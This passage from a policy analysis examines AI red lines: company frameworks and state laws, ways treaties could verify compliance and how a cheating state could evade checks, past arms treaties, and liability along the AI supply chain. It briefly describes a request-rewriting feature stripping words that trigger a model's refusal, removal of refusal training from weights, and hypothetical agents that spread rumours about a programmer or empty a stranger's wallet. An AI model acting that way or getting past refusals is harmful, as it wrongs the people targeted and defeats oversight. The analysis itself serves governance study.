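The companies keep their legal documents separate from their own policies. OpenAI offers its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to satisfy SB 53. It covers smaller catastrophes than the *Preparedness Framework*, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and its top tier for cyber-attack uses almost the same words as the *Preparedness Framework*'s Critical threshold. It bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high, but the promise to halt development appears only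 in the *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic likewise calls its scaling policy voluntary and meets SB 53 through a separate document. A prosecutor would find the compliance documents easier to enforce, but they are also where the companies have least reason to promise more than the law demands.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the state legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the closest any American state had come to a red line on frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's that requires developers to publish a framework and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

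Both laws depend heavily on what companies report about themselves. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have addressed this by having the state license private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some injury claims. The private organisations could hire specialists more easily than a state office can, but one that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient.

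The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives officials more power. Signing is voluntary, but the Code explains how to meet duties that the AI Act imposes on companies whether or not they sign. Under the Code, a developer analyses its risks, decides whether they are acceptable and describes its safeguards. A template by METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, follows the same structure. The developer still sets its own red lines, but it must give its reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office, which can disagree. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

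The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

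| Source of the promise | Who sets the line | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy alone | The company | Its managers and board, and any reviewers it invites | Damage to its reputation |
| California's SB 53 | The company | The company, with incident reports to the state and protection for whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The company | The company, with reports to a new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
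| EU Code of Practice and AI Act | The company, subject to the AI Office | The AI Office and, in most cases, outside evaluators | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
| White House Accord | The company | An outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |

An auditor could still make the Accord useful, since SB 53 does not require one. If an auditor publicly reported that a company had ignored its own threshold, customers, investors and state attorneys general would have evidence to act on. But a company can leave or reinterpret the Accord when a threshold becomes expensive, which is when an outside check matters most. The government behind the Accord is also in an awkward position to protect company red lines, because four days before the signing it won the right to exclude Anthropic for refusing to give up two of its own.

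These measures would do little for D. Suppose company A published a policy of never releasing a model that could make sexual images of recognisable people, and then released one. The state laws and the Code's safety rules deal with catastrophic or systemic risks, so they would not hold A to that promise. A might face a claim that it had deceived its customers, but it could probably avoid one by changing the policy before the release.

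## How could red lines agreed between states be checked and enforced?

A company that drops its own red line usually cites its rivals as the reason. Governments would do the same, so a treaty on AI would need a way for each government to check whether the others were complying. For example, the United States and China might agree not to train models above a certain size until testers had checked them for dangerous weapons skills. Both would be safer if both complied, but neither would want to comply alone.

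### Proving compliance to a rival

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, borrows two terms from computer security. The "Prover" tries to show that it has complied but may be lying, and the "Verifier" doubts its claim. Under a treaty between rivals, each government takes both roles, and each wants to convince the other without handing over its models, training data or military secrets.

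The Prover begins by declaring its large collections of AI chips and what it has used them for. The Verifier then needs to answer four questions:

- Did the chips do the work that the Prover declared? A cheat could describe a forbidden training run as weather forecasting.
- Did the declared work comply with the rule? A cheat could declare a run honestly and hope nobody noticed that it lacked a required safety test.
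- Did the declared chips do anything else?
- Does the Prover have other chips that it has not declared?

Some rules require fewer checks. To enforce a cap on the number of chips a country owns, for example, the Verifier only has to rule out hidden chips, because the cap doesn't restrict how declared chips are used.

Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. They track chips because chips have few uses outside AI, unlike electricity, and take up a lot of space, unlike data or algorithms. B's image app could run on a handful of chips and C's request would take seconds, so the scheme would cover neither, and a treaty against sexual deepfakes would depend on national police. Most of these methods also couldn't verify the Trump–Xi understanding on military AI that Lawder and Chiacu reported, because counting chips doesn't reveal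 how a commander reached a decision.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six "layers". Each layer could in principle answer all four questions if governments built it in full.

| Layer | What it observes | What it can check | Readiness in 2025 | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The code, data and models a chip handles | Almost any rule on large models, such as a required safety test | Some chips have early versions, which attackers can probably break | Only a pass or fail if the features hold, but possibly whole models if they fail |
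| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Whether a known data centre did only the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware | Anything in the traffic, if the tap has a hidden spying function |
| Physical sensors | Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals | Limits on the amount of computing, and large undeclared jobs | Engineers could fit them to existing chips, but technical problems remain | Training data and code, if they leak while inspectors repeat sample work |
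| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know and choose to report | Any rule whose breach staff would notice | Usable at short notice | Trade secrets, if staff go beyond the agreed subjects |
| Interviews | What staff say, and where their accounts conflict | Any rule whose breach staff would notice | Usable at short notice | Trade secrets, if questions go beyond the agreed subjects |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and informants | Any rule, including one broken at a secret site | Already in use | Whatever the spies can obtain |

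Security features inside chips would give the Verifier the clearest view. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could sign a record of the code and data that produced each model. Another feature, Confidential Computing, would let the Verifier test a model without seeing it. Both sides would examine the test program beforehand, the model would go in encrypted, and only the result would come out. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of confidential testing with Anthropic.

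The weakness is that the Prover keeps the chips in its own buildings and has plenty of time to attack them. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security components. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million AI chips would cost $120 billion.

Taps and sensors avoid some of this trouble because they are separate devices that both sides can inspect before installation. If a data centre declares a job that should draw 60 megawatts and its meters show 100, inspectors can ask what used the other 40. They can also rerun randomly chosen parts of a declared training run and check whether the results match, using computers that the Verifier supplies and the Prover guards against leaks. But sensor readings are imprecise. If they are accurate only to within 5 per cent,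 a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000, which counts as large-scale under Baker and colleagues' definition.

Methods that rely on people need no new technology. Building a leading model takes hundreds of people (OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4), and any of them might reveal a violation. In a formal whistleblower programme, employees could see some of what their employer had declared and regularly meet inspectors in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. A government could respond by confining the forbidden work to a few loyal people, which will become easier if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

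Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until researchers solve the remaining problems. They found little funding for that research. The main grants they cite are $4.1 million awarded in 2024 and between $2 million and $10 million expected in 2025.

### Why a cheat looks for the weakest route

Suppose a country's declared data centres are monitored using three independent methods, each with a 40 per cent chance of detecting a forbidden training run. The chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent, so together they have a 78 per cent chance of detecting it. Suppose also that only one of the three, intelligence-gathering, could find a hidden data centre, again with a 40 per cent chance. A government that has decided to cheat will build a hidden data centre, so the real chance of catching it under the treaty is 40 per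 cent.

Baker and colleagues state as a general principle that the Verifier's overall chance of detecting a violation is roughly its chance on whichever of the four questions it answers worst. This affects where governments should spend their money. A fourth method at the declared data centres would raise the chance of detection there to 87 per cent but leave the overall chance at 40 per cent. A second method for finding hidden sites, such as tracking chips from the factory to the scrapyard, would raise the overall chance to 64 per cent.

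Even the 78 per cent figure is optimistic if the methods are not independent. Interviews and whistleblower programmes draw on the same staff, so a small, loyal team would defeat both. A cheat could also do half the work at a hidden site and half on declared chips, so that neither half looked large. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at about half the amount the treaty is meant to stop. But hidden data centres are expensive and need builders and suppliers who might talk, so some cheats would accept a higher risk of detection to avoid the cost.

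### Why absence is harder to prove than a number

Inspectors can count chips and add up the evidence left by a large training run, which uses a great deal of computing over several months, but a model's abilities leave no such evidence until somebody uses them.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could guarantee that American systems lack certain abilities, such as designing decisive new weapons, or would refuse to use them no matter who asked. Rivals would have to believe this of every system they knew about, and also believe that there were no systems they didn't know about.

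Hidden systems bring back the problem of hidden data centres. For known systems, a clean test record can only put an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves, and there are further difficulties:

- Dangerous skills may appear as a by-product of general ability. A developer would have to find and remove them, since merely not adding them would not be enough.
- Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse. An inspector who tests a model on Monday would still need proof that nobody had altered it by Tuesday.
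- A harmless model could help to build a successor that is not harmless.
- AI could assist with ordinary scientific research whose results somebody then turns into a weapon.

Secrecy makes all of this worse, because the access that would convince a rival might also teach it how to build a better model.

Promises about intentions are no easier to check. Governments often try to show good faith by making a visible sacrifice. Patell and Guest argue that this fails when a state could gain overwhelming power, because an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from being believed and will make the same sacrifice. Officials also change, and a government that is sincere now may not be once it has the advantage. But Patell and Guest suggest that partial reassurance could be enough to stop rivals from taking drastic action, because rivals may doubt that such an advantage is possible.

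The practical option for treaty drafters is to replace a limit on what a model can do with a limit on something countable. For example, a treaty could ban any training run above a set size unless inspectors have tested the model. This kind of limit is less precise, because computing power is a poor proxy for any particular harm.

### What three treaties did about violators

Supporters of red lines often cite earlier treaties, and three of them show how much depends on what inspectors can see.

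| Treaty | What it prohibits | Who checks | What happened after a major violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (in force 1997) | Making, keeping or using chemical weapons | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects declared sites and chemical plants | Syria joined in 2013 but went on using chemical weapons, and members suspended its voting rights in 2021 |
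| Biological Weapons Convention (in force 1975) | Developing, making or keeping biological weapons | No inspectorate, although a member may complain to the UN Security Council | The Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme, which Russia's president acknowledged in 1992, and nobody imposed a penalty under the treaty |
| Montreal Protocol (agreed 1987) | Producing and consuming ozone-destroying chemicals, in stages | Governments report their own figures, and scientists measure the gases in the air | Scientists detected new emissions of a banned gas in 2018 and traced much of them to eastern China, which tightened enforcement, and emissions fell |

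The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* points out that chemical weapons inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. Syria's case shows that a state may not declare everything it has. Red lines for AI would be harder to check, because no laboratory test can identify a dangerous ability in a model as certainly as one can identify a nerve agent in a sample. Destruction is also harder to confirm, since somebody may have kept a copy of a deleted model, whereas a destroyed shell is gone.

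Biological weapons are a closer but discouraging comparison. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, notes that brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons and that remote verification is difficult without consent. AI also has both peaceful and dangerous uses. But training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, while making a biological weapon doesn't require a large factory, so inspectors are more likely to detect the training than the weapons production. That advantage disappears once training ends, because a finished model, like a bacterial culture, is small and easy to copy.

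The Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, worked partly because anyone can detect those chemicals by sampling the atmosphere, without a government's permission. Training an AI model can't be detected this way. Manufacturers also had substitute chemicals to sell, whereas nobody yet knows how to make a general-purpose model that reliably keeps every useful skill but lacks the dangerous ones.

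The ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them a reason to join. An AI treaty might be able to do the same by restricting trade in chips. Some of the cooperation this would require is developing. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, promised in November to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. China is not among them, and its foreign ministry responded by criticising closed, exclusive groupings. For the ozone treaty's method to work, China would need to be able to join.

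### Would rivals keep an agreement?

Lewis describes calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as disconnected from reality. He says the Cold War treaties followed the Cuban Missile Crisis because leaders on both sides feared the same war. He sees no similar consensus today that AI's risks need a joint response, since China seems to believe it can manage them without pausing development. He also suspects China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down, and thinks every additional participant would make a deal harder to reach.

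Suppose two governments are each deciding whether to race or hold back, and a higher score means a better outcome. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each government has an incentive to race whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), so both race and end up worse off than if they had held back.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* appeals to states' shared interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders, and that interest changes the scores. Suppose racing risks a catastrophe that would also hit the winner, so that a state racing alone gets only 2, its rival gets 0, and two racing states get 1 each. Holding back is now the best response to a rival that holds back (3 instead of 2), but racing is still the best response to a rival that races. Each government wants to comply if it is confident that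 the other will, and verification can provide that confidence. With the original scores, verification helps only if someone can punish a state that cheats.

States' shared interest in a red line depends largely on whether governments believe that crossing it would harm them even if they beat their rivals. This is plausible for an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control, but much less so for autonomous weapons, where the winner may escape the harm. A treaty that covered all of these red lines would be only as stable as the red line where that interest is weakest.

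The campaign also notes that states concluded the Biological Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite Cold War hostility. But the Soviet Union kept a secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention, so these treaties seem to be better evidence that rivals will sign an agreement than that they will obey it.

Events since Lewis wrote in August have weakened his claim that China will not engage. In September China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and before the November summit Bessent said they would work on sharing ways to test advanced systems. The channel was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA. Neither side has to give anything up to run such a channel, so the agreement is little evidence of whether either would accept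 inspectors.

### From treaty to national law to inspection

The campaign proposes three levels of enforcement. A treaty would list the prohibitions, so companies could not avoid them by moving abroad. National governments would write the list into their own law, license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would check that governments and companies complied.

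Suppose a treaty prohibited releasing any model that gives substantial help with nerve agents, and company A had moved from image models to a large general-purpose model. A's government would license the company and require it to declare its chips and training runs. International inspectors would check the declarations and test the model in a secure facility, taking only the result out with them. If A cheated, its national regulator would fine it or shut the project down. If the government had known and said nothing, other states could treat its silence as evidence that it was involved.

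Many findings would be ambiguous, so Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps, starting with a request for clarification and moving to a concentrated investigation, more intrusive inspection, a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips and partial penalties. A state that refused to cooperate could be presumed guilty, as already happens with nuclear inspections.

The IAEA refers serious cases to governments, mainly through the Security Council, rather than punishing violations itself, and the United States and China can each veto a Council resolution. Enforcement of AI red lines would therefore fall to individual states. They could stop complying themselves, impose sanctions, cut off chip supplies or, at the extreme, launch an attack, but each of these would also hurt the state that did it.

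The size of the penalty would have to reflect the chance of being caught. If a state has a 40 per cent chance of being caught cheating, and gains nothing when caught, the penalty must be worth more than one and a half times the gain from undetected cheating for cheating to be a loss on average. At 78 per cent, a little over a quarter of that gain is enough. Patell and Guest's worry also applies here, because a state that gained overwhelming power might be beyond punishment. Inspectors would therefore have to catch the violation before the model was finished.

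Engineers could build some enforcement into the hardware, with chips or servers that stop working unless somebody regularly renews their licence. This would stop a violation without any vote. But whoever controlled the licences could switch off a rival's AI industry during an unrelated quarrel, so some proposals would require several parties to approve each shutdown. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to accept even that version soon.

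National oversight isn't ready either. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an opinion article published after the September summit, note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has wide powers over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies, with no single specialised body. Governments can't make reliable declarations to each other if they don't know what their own companies are doing. Either country could pass reporting laws without the other's agreement, and they would be useful even without a treaty.

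Agreements that rely on counting chips will also become harder to verify over time. As chips improve and training methods become more efficient, a model that needs thousands of chips today will need far fewer, and eventually its training will be too small for inspectors to detect. Baker and colleagues accept this and think verification should focus on the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against capabilities that will later spread. On that view, a treaty could keep a dangerous capability out of reach for some years but could not enforce a permanent ban.

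## On what principle should responsibility be divided along the supply chain?

People will sometimes cross a red line, whether it comes from a parliament, a company or a treaty, and somebody then has to bear the loss. One way to decide who is to ask who deserves the blame. Another is to ask whose liability would prevent the next case at the lowest cost. Both approaches hold C responsible, but they can give different answers for A and B.

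### What each party knows and controls

Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability is coherent only if the same party knows about a risk and can control it. In D's case, no party meets that condition for the whole chain.

| Party | What it knows | What it can change | What it is unlikely to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which trained the model | How the model fails in testing, and roughly what is in its training data | The training data, the model's refusals and any built-in filter | What B's customers ask for |
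| B, which runs the app | Who uses the app, and what they request and complain about | Filters on requests and images, human review, and bans on accounts | Why the model fails, and when A will change it |
| C, who made the image | The purpose, and that D did not consent | Whether to make the image at all | How the safeguards work |

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why this knowledge isn't passed down the chain. Companies withhold it for commercial reasons, they may not notice a risk they have created, and some risks appear only when parts from different companies are combined. Suppose A's model refuses requests containing certain words, and B adds a feature that rewrites customers' requests in richer language. The rewriting may remove the words that trigger the refusal, although neither part is faulty on its own.

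They would keep the regulated user of the system primarily responsible, but share some responsibility with others according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. This is sensible, but different parties can meet different criteria. For example, B knows more about its customers, while A may be better able to stop them.

Some evidence suggests that knowledge of AI risks is uneven in practice. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and used language models to identify each system's provider and deployer, as defined in the EU's AI Act. For the 1,901 incidents that involved companies with suitable filings at the US securities regulator, they checked whether the company had already warned investors about that type of harm. Companies had done so in 58 per cent of incidents when they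 provided the system, 38 per cent when they both provided and deployed it, and 24 per cent when they only deployed it.

This is only weak evidence that developers know more about how their systems fail. Companies write these filings for investors, and may omit known risks that would cost them little. The provider figure is probably also partly due to Tesla, which had warned of the relevant risk in 93 per cent of its incidents and sells mostly to private drivers.

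The study also shows that it can be hard to establish who held each role. Two language models labelled a sample of the same incidents, and their agreement (1 is perfect) was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers but only 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) accounted for 76 per cent of the 1,901 incidents. Of all 9,001 incidents, however, 3,828 involved malicious actors or misuse, and the records named no provider or deployer in 1,706 of those.

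D's case would be one of the 3,828, and only B could appear in the record. Allmendinger and colleagues linked each incident to the provider and deployer of the finished system. This would exclude A, the supplier of a model inside the system, and C, a private user who doesn't count as a deployer. That approach suits a study of company disclosures, but its figures can't show how often a model developer or a user was to blame.

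### Where blame goes astray

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a case of this kind involving nH Predict, a tool used by the American health insurer UnitedHealth. According to a lawsuit, the tool denied care that physicians had approved, and the company knew it had a 90 per cent error rate but kept using it because fewer than 1 per cent of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. If so, the reviewers can defend a decision by saying they relied on the tool, even though its engineers can say they built it only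 as a guide.

A party can be responsible for a harm that would have happened without it. If ten people push a car off a cliff, each has done wrong, even if any nine could have managed it. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2026) similarly argues that no party has complete control over complex technologies but many have some, so their responsibilities overlap. Among other things, it suggests that the law could presume every stakeholder liable unless the stakeholder proves that it owed no duty of care. D would then not need to find out which company's decision let the image through. But this presumption would also expose minor contributors to lawsuits, and it doesn't settle how much each party owes.

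Another worry is that there may be nobody to blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can create a "responsibility gap", in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (quoted in *The Start Button Problem*, 2025). A manufacturer can answer for behaviour it programmed, but a learning machine may act in ways its manufacturer could not foresee. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Matthias argued that society must therefore either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

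There is no such gap in D's case, because C asked for the image. Suppose instead that C had asked the app to show D on a beach, and the app had returned a nude. C would then be innocent, and nobody at A or B would have chosen that result. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the problem into four gaps, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises. Applied to the beach picture, they are:

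- a culpability gap, if nobody deserves blame for the nude image;
- a moral accountability gap, if nobody can explain to D why the app produced it;
- a public accountability gap, if B is a public body and citizens get no explanation either;
- an active responsibility gap, if nobody was aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent it.

The best reply to Matthias is that a company can foresee a type of failure without foreseeing each instance. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025) argues that companies already know that AI models fabricate, reproduce bias and fail in unfamiliar settings, so they have a duty to prepare for those failures. B could not have predicted the beach picture, but it could have learned by testing that its app sometimes undresses people. A second reply, from the lawyers Daniel Gervais and John Nay, is that courts already attribute intentions to corporations,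 which have no minds, so they can attribute a system's conduct to the people or companies behind it without deciding whether the system is autonomous (their paper is described in Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*). California has taken a step in this direction by barring defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously (Mondaq, *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*).

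These replies show that the law can always require someone to compensate D, but not that someone always deserves punishment. The philosopher John Danaher calls this problem a "retribution gap". The gap is real, but trying to fill it may do more harm than leaving it open, because the easiest person to punish is often whoever happened to be nearest the harm.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the company and its technology. For example, B might hire a moderator to check 2,000 images an hour, which leaves 1.8 seconds for each, and then dismiss the moderator when an image of D gets through. Harvard JOLT Digest, a law journal's online publication, warns that legal duties of human oversight can make this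 worse, because merely operating a system that nobody could oversee properly becomes a breach.

Still, the nearest person is sometimes at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators had found that the driver was looking at a phone and that Uber's safety procedures were inadequate. Elish's idea helps to explain why prosecutors charged only the driver, but it doesn't make the driver blameless. Blame should depend on whether a careful person in the same position, with the same time and information, would have prevented the harm. The moderator with 1.8 seconds per image probably could not have prevented it, whereas C could have done so by not asking.

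### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should aim to minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. When it is unclear who should pay, the law should place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on that comparison.

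Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that somebody publishes a trick for making B's app produce sexual images of real people. If that happens, a hundred people in D's position each suffer harm worth $100,000, or $10 million in total. A could build a filter into its model, and B could have staff review suspicious requests.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of the harm | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
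|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| B's review only | $30,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $130,000 |
| A's filter only | $60,000 | 0.5% | $50,000 | $110,000 |
| Both | $90,000 | 0.3% | $30,000 | $120,000 |

The filter alone is the best choice, because adding the review would cost $30,000 but prevent only another $20,000 of expected harm. A is therefore the cheapest cost avoider, even though B's precaution costs less. If A has to bear the whole loss, it will compare $200,000 with $110,000 and install the filter.

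Splitting the loss equally gives both companies weaker incentives to take precautions, because each pays for its own precautions but only half of the expected harm. It seems fairer, though, since both companies contributed.

| | B reviews | B does not review |
|---|---|---|
| **A installs the filter** | A pays $75,000, B pays $45,000 | A pays $85,000, B pays $25,000 |
| **A does not install the filter** | A pays $50,000, B pays $80,000 | A pays $100,000, B pays $100,000 |

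If A installs the filter, B saves $20,000 by not reviewing, and A has no reason to remove the filter because that would raise its cost from $85,000 to $100,000. But if B reviews, A saves $25,000 by not installing the filter, and B has no reason to stop reviewing. Both arrangements are stable, so the companies may settle on the review, which costs $20,000 more overall. Each company also prefers that the other act, so both may wait, leaving the public with no protection.

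Dividing the loss unequally can solve this problem. The review-only arrangement is stable as long as B's share of the $100,000 of harm that the review prevents exceeds the review's $30,000 cost. If A bears more than 70 per cent of the loss, B's share is too small, and only the filter is stable. If A bears less than 40 per cent, the filter costs A more than it saves A, and only the review is stable. A court therefore needs to put most of the loss on the right party, but it doesn't need to calculate the shares exactly.

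There is a good argument that responsibility should usually fall on the developer. Center for Humane Technology's *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* argues that a law-and-economics approach requires placing liability primarily on developers. The worked case supports this view more strongly when many apps use the same model. If ten apps each carry the same risk, one filter in A's model reduces the total expected cost to $560,000, while ten separate reviews reduce it only to $1.3 million.

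But A's filter is in the model, so it applies to every customer. It might block the work of a company that makes medical illustrations, for example, and the table leaves out that cost. In the single-app case, B's review would be the better choice if the filter prevented legitimate work worth more than $20,000 a year. The developer is therefore the cheapest cost avoider when it can block the harmful use precisely, but often isn't when it can only do so by removing a generally useful ability.

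### Negligence, strict liability and empty pockets

Learned Hand, an American judge, suggested in 1947 that a defendant is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. A's filter costs $60,000 and prevents $150,000 of expected harm if B does nothing, or $70,000 if B reviews, so A is negligent without it in either case. Once A has the filter, B isn't negligent for failing to review. A court that knew these figures could avoid the problem of two stable arrangements.

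In practice, the court would have to get the figures from the two companies, each of which gains by disputing them. Under strict liability, the court needs less information from them, because A works out for itself whether the filter is worth buying. A court or legislature still has to decide who should be strictly liable, but it can decide this once for a whole class of cases.

In 1980 the economist Steven Shavell identified another difference: negligence does little to control how much of a risky activity people undertake. Suppose A earns $100,000 a year from licensing the model to B, before paying for the filter. With the filter, A makes $40,000, and under negligence it owes nothing more because it has been careful. People in D's position still bear $50,000 of expected harm a year, so the licence costs society more than it is worth. Under strict liability A would have to pay for that harm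 and lose $10,000 a year, so it would raise its price or stop licensing the model to B.

Strict liability has the opposite weakness, because victims who are always compensated have less reason to take care. That matters when a driver and a cyclist could each avoid a collision. It matters much less here, because almost the only precaution D can take is to keep every photograph of D off the internet, and there is no good reason for the law to encourage that.

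Bryan Choi, a law professor cited in DT Next's *Product liability*, notes that lawmakers imposed strict liability on early aviation. Many American states later returned to negligence for damage on the ground, as flying became ordinary and reasonably safe. That history suggests that strict liability for AI could last only until courts have a reliable idea of what careful development involves.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would instead improve negligence law for foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt for many uses. Courts would compensate economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. They would also borrow the "malfunction doctrine" from product liability, which lets a victim infer a defect from the way a product failed without identifying the exact fault. Both changes would help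 D, whose injury is mainly emotional and who has no access to A's training records. Neither would cover harm that occurs despite every reasonable precaution, and strict liability has the advantage there.

Neither rule works on a defendant that can't pay. If A alone is liable but has only $1 million, the most it can lose is $1 million. Its expected payment if it does nothing is 2 per cent of that, or $20,000. The filter costs $60,000, so A doesn't install it, and the total expected cost returns to $200,000. Shavell called this the "judgment-proof" problem. Under strict liability, A would need more than $4 million in assets for the filter to be worth buying. Under negligence, $3 million would be enough, because installing the filter would remove its liability entirely.

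Making B jointly liable would help. If B has to pay the $9 million that A can't, reviewing requests reduces B's expected cost from $180,000 to $120,000, so B will review them. B might reduce its cost further by paying A to install the filter. Compulsory insurance is another possible solution.

If nobody in the chain can pay, lawmakers have to require the precaution in advance. They also have to do so when a harm is so large that no company could cover it, which is one of the strongest arguments for using red lines as well as liability against catastrophic risks. The economic approach also does not aim for zero harm. The best outcome in the table still leaves a 0.5 per cent chance each year that a hundred people suffer what D suffered, which counts as acceptable because further precautions would cost more than they save. Anyone who regards making such images as a red line would reject that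 reasoning, even if the figures were accurate.

### Five layers of choices

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) proposes dividing responsibility by tracing the human decisions behind a system. He sorts them into five layers: choosing the objective that the system learns to pursue, training it, deploying it, using it, and looking after it once it is in use. Every machine-learning system needs an objective before it can learn, and a person has to choose it. Hilbert concludes that there is always a chain of human choices to follow, even if nobody intended the final output.

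One of his examples is an algorithm that American health providers used to choose patients for extra care. Its designers had it predict healthcare costs rather than need, and that choice unintentionally gave Black patients worse access than white patients who were less sick.

Courts would then ask whose decision was involved, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide the responsibility. The more specific a party's intention and the more foreseeable the harm, the larger its share. In D's case, C's intention was the most specific. B chose the audience and the safeguards, and A chose the training data. If D reported the image and B ignored the report, B would also have breached its duty of care after launch.

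The layers are a useful checklist, particularly because they include what companies do after launch. But "intention" seems to be the wrong name for the principle. A intended its model to make realistic pictures, but so did developers whose models never harmed anyone. A developer is careless if it could have foreseen the harm and prevented it at reasonable cost but didn't, which is close to the ordinary test for negligence.

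Hilbert doesn't claim that the layers produce exact percentages. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* reports that he compares shared harm with Superfund, the American law on cleaning up hazardous waste, under which one polluter may have to pay the whole bill if the harm can't be divided. He also proposes that, after a foreseeable harm, a company should have to show that it took adequate care. These additions would do much to get D paid, and they don't depend on the theory of layered intentions.

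### One answerable owner

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, start from how the law treats dogs and wild animals. Weinstock explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) that they assess an AI system by how dangerous it is and how "domesticated" it is, meaning how much control a responsible party has over it.

| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
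|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | "Pomeranian": an airline chatbot that offers a discount the airline doesn't want to honour | "Fox": an agent that spreads rumours about a programmer who rejected its code |
| **More dangerous** | "Pit bull": a military AI system | "Wolf": an agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet |

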